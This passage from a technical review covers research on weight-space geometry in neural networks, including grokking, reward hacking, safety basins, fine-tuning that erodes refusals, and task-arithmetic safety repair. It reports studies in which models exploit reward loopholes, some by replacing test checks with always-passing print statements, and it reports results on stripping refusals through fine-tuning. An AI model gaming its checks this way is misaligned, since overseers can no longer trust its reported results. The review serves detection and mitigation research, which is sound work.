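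The measurements support this better than the formulas do. For the network in this experiment, the formula for memorising solutions gives at most about 27,000 and the one for generalising solutions gives about 81,000, which is the opposite of the expected order. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, and Cullen and colleagues warn that trained networks may fall below the generalising figure. The coefficient would also decline gradually if one algorithm slowly replaced the other, so a gradual decline doesn't show that the network crossed a border between regions of weight space.

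The coefficient would not help with every shortcut either. In the two-weight model, the strip of settings with a loss below ε has a width proportional to √ε, so the coefficient is ½ at every point on the zero-loss line, for both the intended rule and the shortcut. It can label a solution only when the two rules differ in complexity, and even then someone has to know which rule is more complex.

### Where training and validation disagree

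*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark) attributes grokking to a mismatch between the training and test losses. Plotted against the overall size of the weights, the training loss is typically L-shaped and the test loss U-shaped, so a network with large weights can fit the training data but fail on new examples.

In October 2026, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues extended this idea to whole regions of weight space in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. One region contains the weights with low loss on the training examples, and another contains those with low loss on the validation examples, which are kept out of training. "Misalignment" here means only that these two regions do not coincide. Grokking happens when they overlap only partly and training enters the first region long before it reaches the overlap. The learning rate, weight decay and starting weights affect the route training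 takes, but on this account they can't produce grokking if the regions already coincide.

They tested the idea on addition modulo 97, with half of the pairs used for training. Under an ordinary random split, the network grokked. They then changed only the split, so that pairs such as (3, 5) and (5, 3) were always either both in the training set or both in the validation set. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, validation accuracy stayed low. As they reduced the share of such pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%, grokking gradually returned.

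Too little information in the training set would also explain this result. Once a network has learned that order doesn't matter, (3, 5) and (5, 3) are the same problem. A random half of the pairs covers about 3,540 of the 4,753 different problems, while the symmetric half covers only about 2,380. Tian and colleagues accept that the symmetric split contains less information and treat this as part of their explanation. The claim that the regions are mismatched adds little by itself, because any network that fits its training data and fails on validation data must be in one region and outside the other.

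They varied the learning rate and weight decay on a harder task and counted the outcomes, because measuring the regions directly would have meant exploring far too many weight settings. As the dataset grew, runs that only memorised disappeared, and runs in which training and validation accuracy rose together became more common. They infer that the regions shrink and line up as data is added.

This is encouraging for memorisation but not for other shortcuts. Memorising gets harder with each new example, whereas a cue present in every example keeps working. In the two-weight model, adding a million examples in which x₁ and x₂ both equal y would leave the same line of zero-loss solutions.

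Tian and colleagues found low-loss paths between independently trained networks that generalise on modular addition, and conjecture that all such solutions form one connected region. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) suggests that memorising and generalising solutions can be more distinct when data is scarce. In its theory, the two can have separate optima when the amount of data is close to the minimum needed to generalise. With 20% of the pairs for addition modulo 127, learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 led to the generalising solution, while 0.005 led to one that did not generalise. The paper's explanation is that small steps keep the network close enough to the generalising optimum to converge to it.

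### When a run commits to a solution

Lin and Wang (2026) asked in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* how late in training a small disturbance can still change the outcome. They saved a network at many points after it had fitted its training data. From each point they started several copies, briefly changed the weight decay, and then resumed training as before. Repeating this for 70 runs on three tasks gave 239,260 copies.

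Lin and Wang measured the test loss along the straight line between the weights of the disturbed copy and the original network once both had reached the same test accuracy. Early disturbances often led to a solution separated from the original by a barrier of higher loss. After later disturbances, the barrier was close to zero, and the only lasting effect was on when the network generalised. More weight decay made this happen sooner, and less made it happen later. In one run on a task about odd and even numbers, this pattern appeared around epochs 5,000 to 5,500, thousands of epochs before accuracy on new examples rose above chance.

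A later copy also has less time to drift away from the original, which could by itself lower the barrier. Lin and Wang doubt this is the main reason, because they followed both sets of copies for several thousand epochs, and disturbances only 500 epochs apart could still have clearly different effects. In modular addition, however, the barriers were already low well before the timing effects became regular.

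These straight-line barriers are between solutions that all generalise, so a barrier here isn't evidence of a shortcut. But the results do suggest that a training run can settle on a linearly connected group of solutions before any behavioural test shows what it has learned.

### Reward hacking and the direction of change

In reward hacking, unlike in grokking, the shortcut usually earns more reward than solving the task as intended, so training tends to move the weights towards it. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this move in the weights in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on 24,379 maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The proxy reward, which the model could raise by using the loophole, climbed to about 0.9 within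 50 steps. The researchers measured the true reward separately, with the loophole removed.

For each weight matrix, Deng and colleagues took the difference from the starting weights at steps 20 and 80 and found the strongest singular direction of each difference on the output side. They computed the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if the direction has not changed. The average cosine was about 0.8 for nearly every type of matrix in a run without hacking. It was roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where the layers with the lowest cosines were sometimes below 0.1.

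The strongest direction of weight change can turn abruptly without the model losing anything it learned earlier. Suppose the weights have changed with strength 3 in one direction and strength 2 in a perpendicular one. If further training raises the 2 to a 4, the strongest direction turns by 90 degrees, even though all of the original change is still there. Deng and colleagues partly address this by repeating the comparison with the five strongest directions, and the gap between the two runs remained.

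They then tried to prevent the turn:

1. They trained the model for a few supervised steps on clean data and recorded the weight differences.
2. For each matrix, they kept the K strongest output directions, as the columns of a matrix U.
3. During reinforcement learning, they replaced each gradient G with UΛUᵀG, where Λ weights each direction by its share of the total strength.

For example, with K = 2 and strengths of 3 and 1, the update keeps 75% of the gradient along one direction, 25% along the other, and none in any other direction. The table gives the true reward and includes results for gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, two methods that favour flat regions of weight space.

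| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The projection delayed hacking considerably but may not have prevented it. With K = 5 or 10, the model avoided hacking until about step 200. If the batch size Deng and colleagues give counts answers rather than problems, two passes through the data take about 190 steps, so the last column stops just before that point. With K = 1, the proxy reward had not reached the hacking level after 400 steps.

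The results are some evidence that hacking has its own directions, since the model could keep its maths ability while updating only a few clean directions. But discarding most of the gradient also slows training, which could delay hacking regardless of which directions were kept. Projecting the gradient onto the same number of random directions would test this, but Deng and colleagues do not report that comparison.

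They describe the work as preliminary, and it covers only one model and one loophole. It compares the routes training runs took, not where they ended. A route can turn sharply and still end close to another run's end point, so the result does not establish that hacking and honest models occupy different regions.

### Is reward hacking a sharp optimum?

Deng and colleagues cite *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) as showing that reward hacking is closely associated with sharp minima. The paper makes a more cautious claim, that hacking "often" corresponds to sharp optima of the proxy reward, where small changes to the weights make the reward fall quickly.

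Their theoretical argument is about similar answers that get very different rewards. If the true reward changes only gradually from one answer to a similar one, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about at least one. They prove a lower bound on the resulting error:

extra error ≥ 2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × P

Error here means the proxy's loss when it predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. P is the probability that two of the model's answers are within a distance δ of each other but differ in proxy reward by more than K, and Lδ is the most that their true rewards can differ. If K = 2, Lδ = 0.1 and P = 10%, the extra error is at least 0.025. A separate step shows that, under certain assumptions, a flat optimum in weight space makes such pairs of answers unlikely.

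The argument assumes that answers vary continuously, but language models produce discrete tokens. Also, while a sharp optimum can indicate a faulty proxy, a faulty proxy may also have flat optima. Ackermann and colleagues say their method could even cause hacking in that case, though they did not observe this.

They also ran experiments. In one, a model with a billion weights learned to summarise forum posts. At each checkpoint, they measured sharpness by changing the weights in 32 random ways and recording the largest fall in reward. Sharpness, the size of the gradient and the error of the proxy all fell together. In another run, a small model learned to fool a language-model judge with extra brackets and HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the hacking began. A growing gradient is weaker evidence of a sharp optimum than measuring sharpness directly, because the gradient may also grow when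 the model finds a new way to earn reward and improves fast.

Gradient regularisation adds a penalty on the squared size of the gradient, which steers training towards flatter regions. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems with gradient regularisation, with no regularisation, and with the standard KL penalty, which keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model.

| Source of reward | Model size | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
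|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The benefit is largest with the judge, which is the easier reward to hack. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, however, both methods that favour flat regions only slowed the hacking, and the true reward still fell to zero. Deng and colleagues may have tuned these methods less carefully than their own. Their loophole may also have a flat optimum, since a trick that works the same way on every problem need not be fragile.

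Sharpness is therefore a plausible warning sign for some hacks, but it does not separate hacks from honest solutions in general. Whether a solution looks sharp also depends on which quantity we measure. In Cullen and colleagues' networks, the curvature and the local learning coefficient fell together during grokking, but afterwards the curvature rose while the coefficient kept falling.

### Stable directions in the activations

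The weights may change direction during reward hacking, but the directions that represent concepts in a model's activations can stay almost fixed. Wu and Tang (2026, *From Rebound to Remedy*) trained two models with 3 to 4 billion weights on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. At first the models often rewrote the tests, but their own solutions failed the new checks. They then went back to trying to solve the problems. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

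Wu and Tang's two models solved problems honestly for a time, but returned to hacking when honest solutions earned too little reward. One model kept solving problems honestly when the problems were easier. Both returned to hacking sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update.

Wu and Tang found a direction for the concept of a shortcut by averaging the difference in activations between the two sentences in each of 60 pairs. The sentences in a pair differed in whether someone took an illegitimate easy way out, and none were about programming. They found directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated in the same way. For all three concepts, the directions in the trained models had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the original model, whether or not training had allowed hacking.

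The models' activations did move further along the shortcut direction as hacking became more common. A score measuring how far along it they were distinguished hacking answers from others with an AUC of 97, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs between 51 and 57. Wu and Tang then used the score to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during training, which suppressed hacking more robustly than removing the direction while the model wrote its answers.

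This finding does not contradict Deng and colleagues' result. Training can change the weights so that a coding problem activates an existing concept more strongly, without changing how the model represents that concept in ordinary sentences. The two studies also used different models and hacks. But the finding does mean that stable directions in the activations are not evidence of stable directions in the weights.

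A direction that tracks hacking may also track other things. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with faulty tests that honest code could not pass. They found one direction for passages where the model hacked and another for passages where it explicitly declined to. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.35, even though the behaviours are opposites. The directions probably overlap because both kinds of passage tend to come when the model is about to finish reasoning and act.

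Meek and colleagues scaled the two directions to the same length and subtracted one from the other to remove the part they share. Limiting the model's activations along the resulting direction reduced hacking without a correspondingly large loss of ability. The weight difference from a hacking run could have a similar problem, because it also contains everything else the model learned during the run, such as how to format its answers.

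## How far a safe model's weights can move

In reward hacking, training moves the weights towards a shortcut. Fine-tuning can also destroy good behaviour that nobody was trying to change. Developers often fine-tune a safe model on their own data and find that it no longer refuses harmful requests. How far the weights can move before this happens is relevant mainly to the neighbourhood sense of separability.

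### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They studied four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. For each model, they drew a random direction in weight space and rescaled each layer's part of it to the length of that layer's weights, so a step of 0.5 moves every layer's weights by half their length. At points along the direction, they gave the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and counted each answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

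All four models kept refusing at about their original rate when the changes to their weights were small, but just beyond a certain distance they stopped refusing almost entirely. The region where the refusal rate stays flat is called the safety basin. It was wider for a LLaMA2 model with 13 billion weights than for the one with 7 billion. The results had a similar shape with another set of harmful requests and an automated judge.

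Some of the models outside the basin were harmful, while others were incoherent. After a step of −0.25 in one direction, LLaMA2 still solved an arithmetic problem but also gave advice on spreading computer viruses. After steps of 0.5 either way, it produced nonsense, which the keyword test counts as a successful attack because it contains no refusal.

Peng and colleagues summarise the landscape in a score called VISAGE, which averages 100 minus the attack success rate over random steps of up to 0.5, counting only steps where that rate is below 100%. LLaMA2 scored 85.3, and LLaMA3 scored 90.4 with LLaMA2's system prompt. Vicuna scored 77.4 in one table and 73.3 in another.

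Read literally, the formula ignores the width of the basin. A model that refuses everything up to a step of 0.1 and nothing beyond it scores 100, and so does one that keeps refusing everything up to 0.4. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest developing a separate measure of width. Later papers have used the score more loosely. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats it as a measure of the basin's volume, and *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) takes a higher score to mean the model stays safe over a wider range of changes.

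The basin also depends on the prompt. When Peng and colleagues removed the system prompt from an older Mistral model, its score fell from 74.1 to 20.8, although the weights were the same. They also tried six prompts designed to defeat refusals. Four worked on LLaMA2, but these were much less effective on some slightly altered versions of the model.

They then fine-tuned LLaMA2 and Vicuna on harmful examples. After 10 examples, attacks succeeded on 85.2% of 520 requests for LLaMA2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. After 100, they succeeded on 95.4% and 96.7%. Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk from fine-tuning, because attacks succeeded less often on LLaMA2, which had the higher score. Two models are weak evidence for that, and the difference between them is small compared with how much safety both lost.

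A plot of the weights after each pass through the 100 harmful examples shows LLaMA2 moving further from its starting point until it leaves the safe region. Mixing in 100 examples of safe behaviour kept the model inside the region and the attack success rate below 2%. But the plot covers a plane chosen to contain the fine-tuned models, so it doesn't show that harmful training moved the weights as far as the edge of the basin in a random direction. Harmful training can make a model unsafe without moving the weights nearly that far.

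### Most directions and the worst one

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, distinguish between the effects of moving a model's weights in most directions and in the worst direction. To test most directions, they added random noise to every weight of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and measured knowledge, maths, coding and refusals. All four abilities had basins, regions in which moving the weights barely changed performance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the coding score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86 with noise of 0.0015 per weight, but it was 0.54 at 0.0045 and zero at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. A model with 0.5 billion weights barely had one, while the basin of a model with 32 billion was nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B.

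This contradicts Peng and colleagues, who found that other abilities decline gradually and concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. The earlier capability tests used the probabilities a model assigned to answers, which change smoothly, whereas Chen and colleagues marked each generated answer right or wrong. The steep edge therefore comes partly from the scoring, like the jump in accuracy in the two-weight model, where the squared error rose smoothly. Rounding may not explain all of the flat part, though. Under noise, Qwen2.5-7B kept refusing a request to hack a government database but worded the refusal differently each time.

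Chen and colleagues used gradients to search for the worst direction, the one in which a weight change of a given length does the most damage. In that direction, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Real fine-tuning falls between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, gave a narrower basin. Fine-tuning on harmful AdvBench answers quickly destroyed refusals but left maths and coding intact. Fine-tuning on insecure code also gave a narrower safety basin than fine-tuning on secure code, although the basins for general knowledge were about equally wide.

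They also adapt a theorem that limits how fast safety can fall in any direction at all. It applies to a noisy version of the model, which adds fresh random noise of size σ to its weights before answering. If p is the noisy model's average safety score before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning moves the weights a distance D, then

safety afterwards ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, Chen and colleagues use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, which gives these guarantees:

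| Distance moved | Guaranteed safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 83% |
| 0.003 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

The distances that models actually move are much larger:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance moved |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 0.003 on every weight | 251 |
| Official long-context version | 152 |
| Alpaca, larger learning rate | 3.14 |
| Alpaca, smaller learning rate | 0.25 |
| Harmful AdvBench answers | 0.071 |

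Harmful training moved the weights less than a three-thousandth as far as the random noise did. The model can lose its refusals while it is still, by distance, deep inside the basin that random changes reveal. All the fine-tuning runs also went well beyond the guarantee, which is nearly worthless by a distance of 0.01. (An appendix gives σ as 0.03 instead of 0.003. That would stretch the guarantee and the random distance tenfold each, so the ratio between them would be the same.)

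### Why a wide region can be thin

The gap between the random and guaranteed distances comes from the number of weights. Noise of size σ on each of n weights has a length of about σ√n, while the guarantee extends only a few multiples of σ. For 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000.

A random step barely moves the weights along a few sensitive directions, as in the earlier example of one shortcut weight among a million. If refusals depend on d directions out of n, those directions account on average for d/n of the step's squared length. For d = 100 and n = 7 billion, that share is about 1.4 in 100 million. Its square root is about 0.00012, so a random step of length 251 moves the weights by only about 0.03 in the sensitive directions. A step of length 0.071 taken entirely within those directions moves the weights more than twice as far along them.

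Random sampling will therefore almost never find the directions in which the safety basin is thin, even with many samples. *AsFT* (2025), which proposes a defence that restricts fine-tuning updates, formally defines a safety basin using two random directions. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* averages across 100 such directions. A basin measured this way can look wide even if fine-tuning on ten harmful examples is enough to move the model out of it.

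Pruning experiments, which delete selected weights, suggest that the sensitive part is small. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), deleting less than 1% of a chat model's neurons made it vulnerable to adversarial prompts, while its accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed above 53%. But removing only the most safety-relevant direction out of 4,096 cut that accuracy to 38%, because the direction was also important for other abilities. To isolate safety, the experimenters had to exclude from the deletion anything that ordinary tasks also needed.

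### How harmless training could reach the thin directions

Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. This is surprising if the sensitive directions are so few, because training on maths problems, for example, should then miss them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on curvature.

They begin with a set of ideal safe answers and define safety loss as the average fall in the log-probability that the model gives them. The loss from a small change Δ to the weights is then approximately

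½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher matrix. To build F, one computes how fast the log-probability of an answer changes with each weight, multiplies these slopes together in pairs, and averages over many answers. F is large in directions where a small change to the weights has a large effect on the answers. If it is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5 in the first and 0.00005 in the second.

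Springer and colleagues then assume three things, which together they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

- A few directions account for nearly all of F.
- At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient is almost perpendicular to these directions.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns the gradient towards them as the weights move.

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H the matrix of its second derivatives. If the weights flow smoothly downhill, their displacement after a short time t is

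−tg + ½t²Hg + smaller terms.

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, so movement in those directions comes mostly from the second term and grows as t². Safety loss depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the gradient had pointed into the sensitive directions from the start, the movement would have grown as t and the loss as t².

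A model with two weights, r and s, shows the mechanism. Suppose safety depends only on s, with a safety loss of 4s², and the fine-tuning loss is −r − rs. At r = s = 0, only a change in r lowers the fine-tuning loss, but once r is positive, raising s lowers it too.

| Time | r | s | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.020 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 0.411 | 0.081 | 0.0263 |

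This is also why they argue against defences that only keep the first updates away from sensitive directions. In the example, such a defence would have nothing to block at the start.

### Gaps in the fourth-power law

The derivation assumes that the original model matches the ideal safe answers exactly, although an appendix relaxes this assumption. It also assumes continuous gradient descent, but real fine-tuning takes finite steps, usually with an optimiser such as AdamW that rescales the gradient. The derivation covers only the beginning of training.

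The proof also has a mathematical problem, because it leaves an error term of order t³ next to the t⁴ term. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the proof doesn't rule out a much smaller loss.

A small change to the example shows that this can happen. Suppose the safety loss is 4(s − r²/2)² instead of 4s². At the starting point, s is still the only sensitive direction and the Fisher matrix is the same. But training moves the weights almost exactly along the curve s = r²/2, where the loss is zero. At time 0.2 the safety loss is about 0.00000016, ten thousand times lower than in the original example. The sensitive direction rotates as r grows, so the movement that looked dangerous at the start is nearly harmless. In another appendix, Springer and colleagues require the bending of the path to outweigh such rotation. That requirement excludes this example, but it is missing from their main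 statement of the law, and the t³ term remains in the appendix too.

The law may still describe many real training runs, and experiments could test this. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets. They estimated the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from the compressed gradients of 100 safe answers. A few directions dominated the curvature, as the theory requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have curvature in at most 100 independent directions, so some of this concentration is automatic.

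They next measured how strongly each final weight difference overlapped with the Fisher matrix, and compared this overlap with the model's harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The original Llama model scored 1.11. Updating all its weights raised the score to between 1.38 and 1.77 with three ordinary datasets, 3.82 with risky financial advice, 3.65 with bad medical advice, and 4.51 with openly harmful answers. The overlap was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. However, it was not distinctively high for 100 Alpaca examples that other researchers had selected for their tendency to break safety, although these raised harmfulness to 3.70. With LoRA, overlap and harm had no clear relation.

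None of this tests the fourth-power law. The experiments compare models at the end of training, and Springer and colleagues say that measuring the relevant curvature still takes too much compute. One could test the law with less compute by recording the log-probability of safe answers at many early steps. If the law holds, doubling the number of steps should multiply the loss by about 16, while immediate overlap would multiply it by about 4.

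*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) comes closer to such a test by following the weights at every step. As Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 harmless examples, its weights drifted steadily in directions associated with danger, but most of the loss of safety came only after they had drifted substantially. Either a fourth-power curve or a basin with a sharp edge could produce this pattern. The two are hard to distinguish using refusal rates, which turn gradual changes in probability into yes-or-no outcomes.

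### A hundred harmless examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied harmless fine-tuning in more detail. They took Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both as released and after extra training to refuse harmful requests, and trained each version on examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of harmful requests on which attacks on Llama succeeded.

| Version of Llama | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
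|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |

A perfect safety record before fine-tuning gave little protection. LoRA helped considerably with 100 examples but much less with 5,000. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety helped somewhat, but one selection method still left attack success between 53% and 55%.

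Guo and colleagues describe the damage as asymmetric, with safety collapsing while other abilities decline only mildly. That description fits Qwen better than Llama. When attack success on the released Qwen model rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's MMLU score fell further, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so some of its lost refusals may be part of more general damage.

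They also found that the Fisher matrix for refusals was more concentrated than the one for science questions. On average, the strongest direction in each block carried 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Extra safety training cut the highest curvature for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then multiplied it by 11.2 in one matrix of the last layer, but multiplied the curvature for science questions there by only 1.2.

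The flattening is hard to reconcile with the curvature theory. With a Fisher matrix a hundred times smaller, the same movement should reduce safety by a hundredth as much, yet attack success on the most heavily trained Llama model still rose to 59.6%. The model may have moved too far for the approximation to hold, or the Fisher matrix may be measuring confidence. If a model gives a refusal probability p, its gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, so raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the squared gradient a hundredfold. By the same reasoning, the later rise in curvature could be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. But a change in confidence alone wouldn't explain why the curvature rose in the last layers while it kept falling in the middle ones.

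Guo and colleagues take the location as evidence that the damaged model still detects harmful requests, but that this detection no longer triggers a refusal. When they copied activations from the safe model into the damaged one, those taken after the last layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. That result is almost inevitable, because those activations determine the next word almost directly. Starting the damaged model's answer with "I'm sorry" provides better evidence. It reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, with no change to the weights.

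### The way back

Developers may be able to train a model so that its weights can move further before it stops behaving well. Chen and colleagues trained a small language model while adding random noise to its weights. Before fine-tuning, its loss on ordinary web text was slightly worse than a normally trained model's (2.97 against 2.94). After both were fine-tuned on Alpaca, its loss on web text was better (3.37 against 3.49), so the resistance to random changes extended to at least one kind of useful training. The model had only 127 million weights and no safety training, so the experiment does not show that noise would protect a model's refusals from fine-tuning on harmful data.

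Moving a model from complying with harmful requests back to refusing them is no harder. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring attack success back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 after training on 5,000. A small amount of the right training can therefore move a model in either direction. Models that refuse harmful requests keep refusing under large random changes to their weights, but they are still close to models that comply.

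A limit on how far fine-tuning may move the weights would therefore be hard to use as a safety test. For Qwen2.5-7B, the guarantee requires a limit well below 0.01. Even the gentler of the two Alpaca runs moved the weights by 0.25, more than three times as far as the harmful run. A limit loose enough to allow ordinary fine-tuning would also have allowed the harmful run.

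## Steering and merging models by adding and subtracting weights

Retraining on a few safety examples can restore a model's refusals. Developers can also try to restore them without retraining the model, by adding the difference between other models' weights to its own. This idea comes from *Editing models with task arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2023) and is relevant to the claim that a behaviour has its own direction in weight space.

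If fine-tuning on task A changes a base model's weights from θ₀ to θ_A, the weight difference is δ_A = θ_A − θ₀. Adding it to a model with weights θ gives

θ_new = θ + λδ_A.

A positive λ improves the model's performance on task A, and a negative λ reduces it. Adding several weight differences to one base model can give it several skills. If A is to B as C is to D, then adding δ_C + δ_B − δ_A can improve performance on D without any training data for D.

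To make the language model GPT-2 less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues first made it more toxic by fine-tuning it on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia articles, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random change of the same size left toxicity at 4.8%, so the reduction depended on the direction of the change.

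They also made an image classifier forget each of eight tasks by subtracting that task's weight difference. Average accuracy on the forgotten task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that subtracting weights aggressively often damages fluency and task performance, and that cautious merging may leave safety problems in place.

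One reason is that the weight difference from training on toxic comments contains everything the model learned from them, including how to write short, informal comments. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) splits this difference into a part it shares with other weight differences and a part unique to it, then subtracts only the unique part. The subtraction harmed other tasks most when only two weight differences were compared. Using more of them to identify the shared part slowed the loss of accuracy, so the original difference had changed more than toxicity.

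### When differences combine without interference

Two weight differences combine without interfering if each changes the model's outputs only on its own task's inputs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* calls this property weight disentanglement. The paper identifies it as the crucial condition for task arithmetic in models that handle both images and text, and finds that it arises during pretraining. If δ_A and δ_B are both added to a disentangled model, it handles task A's inputs as if only δ_A had been added. The two-weight model breaks this condition when a second task also relies on w₂.

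Crisostomi explains the success of addition by treating weight differences as approximate gradients. Suppose fine-tuning consists of a single step of gradient descent on a whole dataset, with learning rate η. Then δ_A = −η∇L_A(θ₀) and δ_B = −η∇L_B(θ₀), so

δ_A + δ_B = −η∇(L_A + L_B)(θ₀).

If two models start from the same weights and each trains for one step on its own task, adding both weight changes to the starting weights gives exactly the same result as one step of training on both tasks together. After more steps, the two runs compute their gradients at different weights, so the sum moves away from the result of joint training. Crisostomi therefore warns that a model that performs well on a task is not necessarily easy to merge.

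A network with output u·v·x shows how the error grows. Suppose u and v both start at 1, task A raises u to 2, and task B raises v to 2. Each change on its own adds x to the output. The merged network outputs 4x rather than the 3x we would get by adding the two effects, because the changes multiply. If each task had raised its weight by only 0.1, the output would be 1.21x instead of 1.2x. Making the changes ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller.

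### Adding safety back

The most obvious safety difference would be an aligned chat model minus its base model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, rejected this because alignment training usually teaches helpfulness along with safety, so the difference would contain both. They took a safe model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and fine-tuned it on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers. Subtracting the resulting unsafe model from the safe one gave them

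δ_safe = θ_safe − θ_unsafe.

They fine-tuned other copies of the safe model on general instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English, on code, or on maths. This made the copies less safe, and they then added half of δ_safe to each. They computed one δ_safe for models trained with LoRA and another for models with all their weights trained, and used each unchanged for all five subjects. The table gives the average share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4.

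| Fine-tuning and test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With half of δ_safe added |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, CatQA | 2.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% |
| All weights, CatQA | 2.2% | 22.2% | 4.7% |
| LoRA, three other tests | 1.5% | 18.6% | 6.2% |
| All weights, three other tests | 1.5% | 9.2% | 1.6% |

The 100 harmful questions came from CatQA, a set of 550 questions that the researchers wrote, so the CatQA results are not fully independent. The improvement was similar on the other three tests. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the repair also reduced harmful answers from the LoRA models from 53.6% to 27.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original model.

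Bhardwaj and colleagues report that the repair lowered task scores by an average of 2.4% for the LoRA models and 0.5% for the others. These are percentages of the whole score, most of which the model had before fine-tuning, so the loss is larger as a share of what fine-tuning added. For the LoRA models, fine-tuning on code had raised the coding score from 11.6% to 15.9%, and the repair lowered it to 14.6%, removing more than a quarter of the gain. But that drop is only two problems on a test of 164, and the maths model lost nothing.

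Later work found a much larger downside on a newer model. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to sort questions by topic, then compared the plain safety difference with a low-rank version of it. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests each model refused.

| Model | Repair | Topic accuracy | AdvBench | HarmfulQA | CatQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
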